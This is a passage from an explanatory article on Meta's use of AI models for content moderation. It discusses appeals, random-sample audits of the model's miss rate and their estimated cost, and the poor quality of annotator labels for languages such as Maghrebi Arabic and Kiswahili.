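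An appeal can provide context the model lacked, for example that the author was quoting an insult to condemn it. In its March pages, Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. It says users can also appeal the removal of a single post, but does not say that a person will decide those appeals.

Appeals are a poor guide to a system's overall accuracy, however. People who don't know the procedure, or don't expect it to help, won't appeal. Someone who posts a coded attack that the model misses has no reason to appeal either, so appeals mostly reveal false positives. The attack's targets can report the post, but if the same model handles the report, it may miss the meaning again.

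Regular audits can find both kinds of error. York and McSherry ask companies to audit their systems for bias, with particular attention to conflict zones, marginalised groups and languages with little training data. They cite leaked Meta documents according to which older systems for detecting terrorist content, which were not large language models, wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time.

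An audit has to include posts that the model was sure about and posts that nobody reported, or it will miss the same errors that confidence scores and appeals miss. The simplest way to include both is to have people judge a random sample. The sample needs roughly 100 violating posts to estimate the model's miss rate, the share of violations it fails to catch, to within about 10 percentage points. If 2.7% of posts break the rules, that requires about 3,700 posts per language, or nearly 300,000 for 80 languages.

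At 65 cents a review, the rate in Levi and colleagues' study, this would cost about $190,000. The real cost would be considerably higher, since several people should judge each post. Hate speech is also only a small part of all violations, so a sample with 100 examples of implicit hate in every language would have to be much larger, unless auditors deliberately searched for likely cases. But Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion last year according to Wallace, could afford even a hundred times the $190,000 estimate.

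Finding qualified annotators may be harder than paying them. York and McSherry cite a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, which found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. Companies had hired too few annotators who speak these languages, and the languages keep changing. An audit using these labels could count a correct verdict as a mistake, or approve a model that had learned the annotators' errors.
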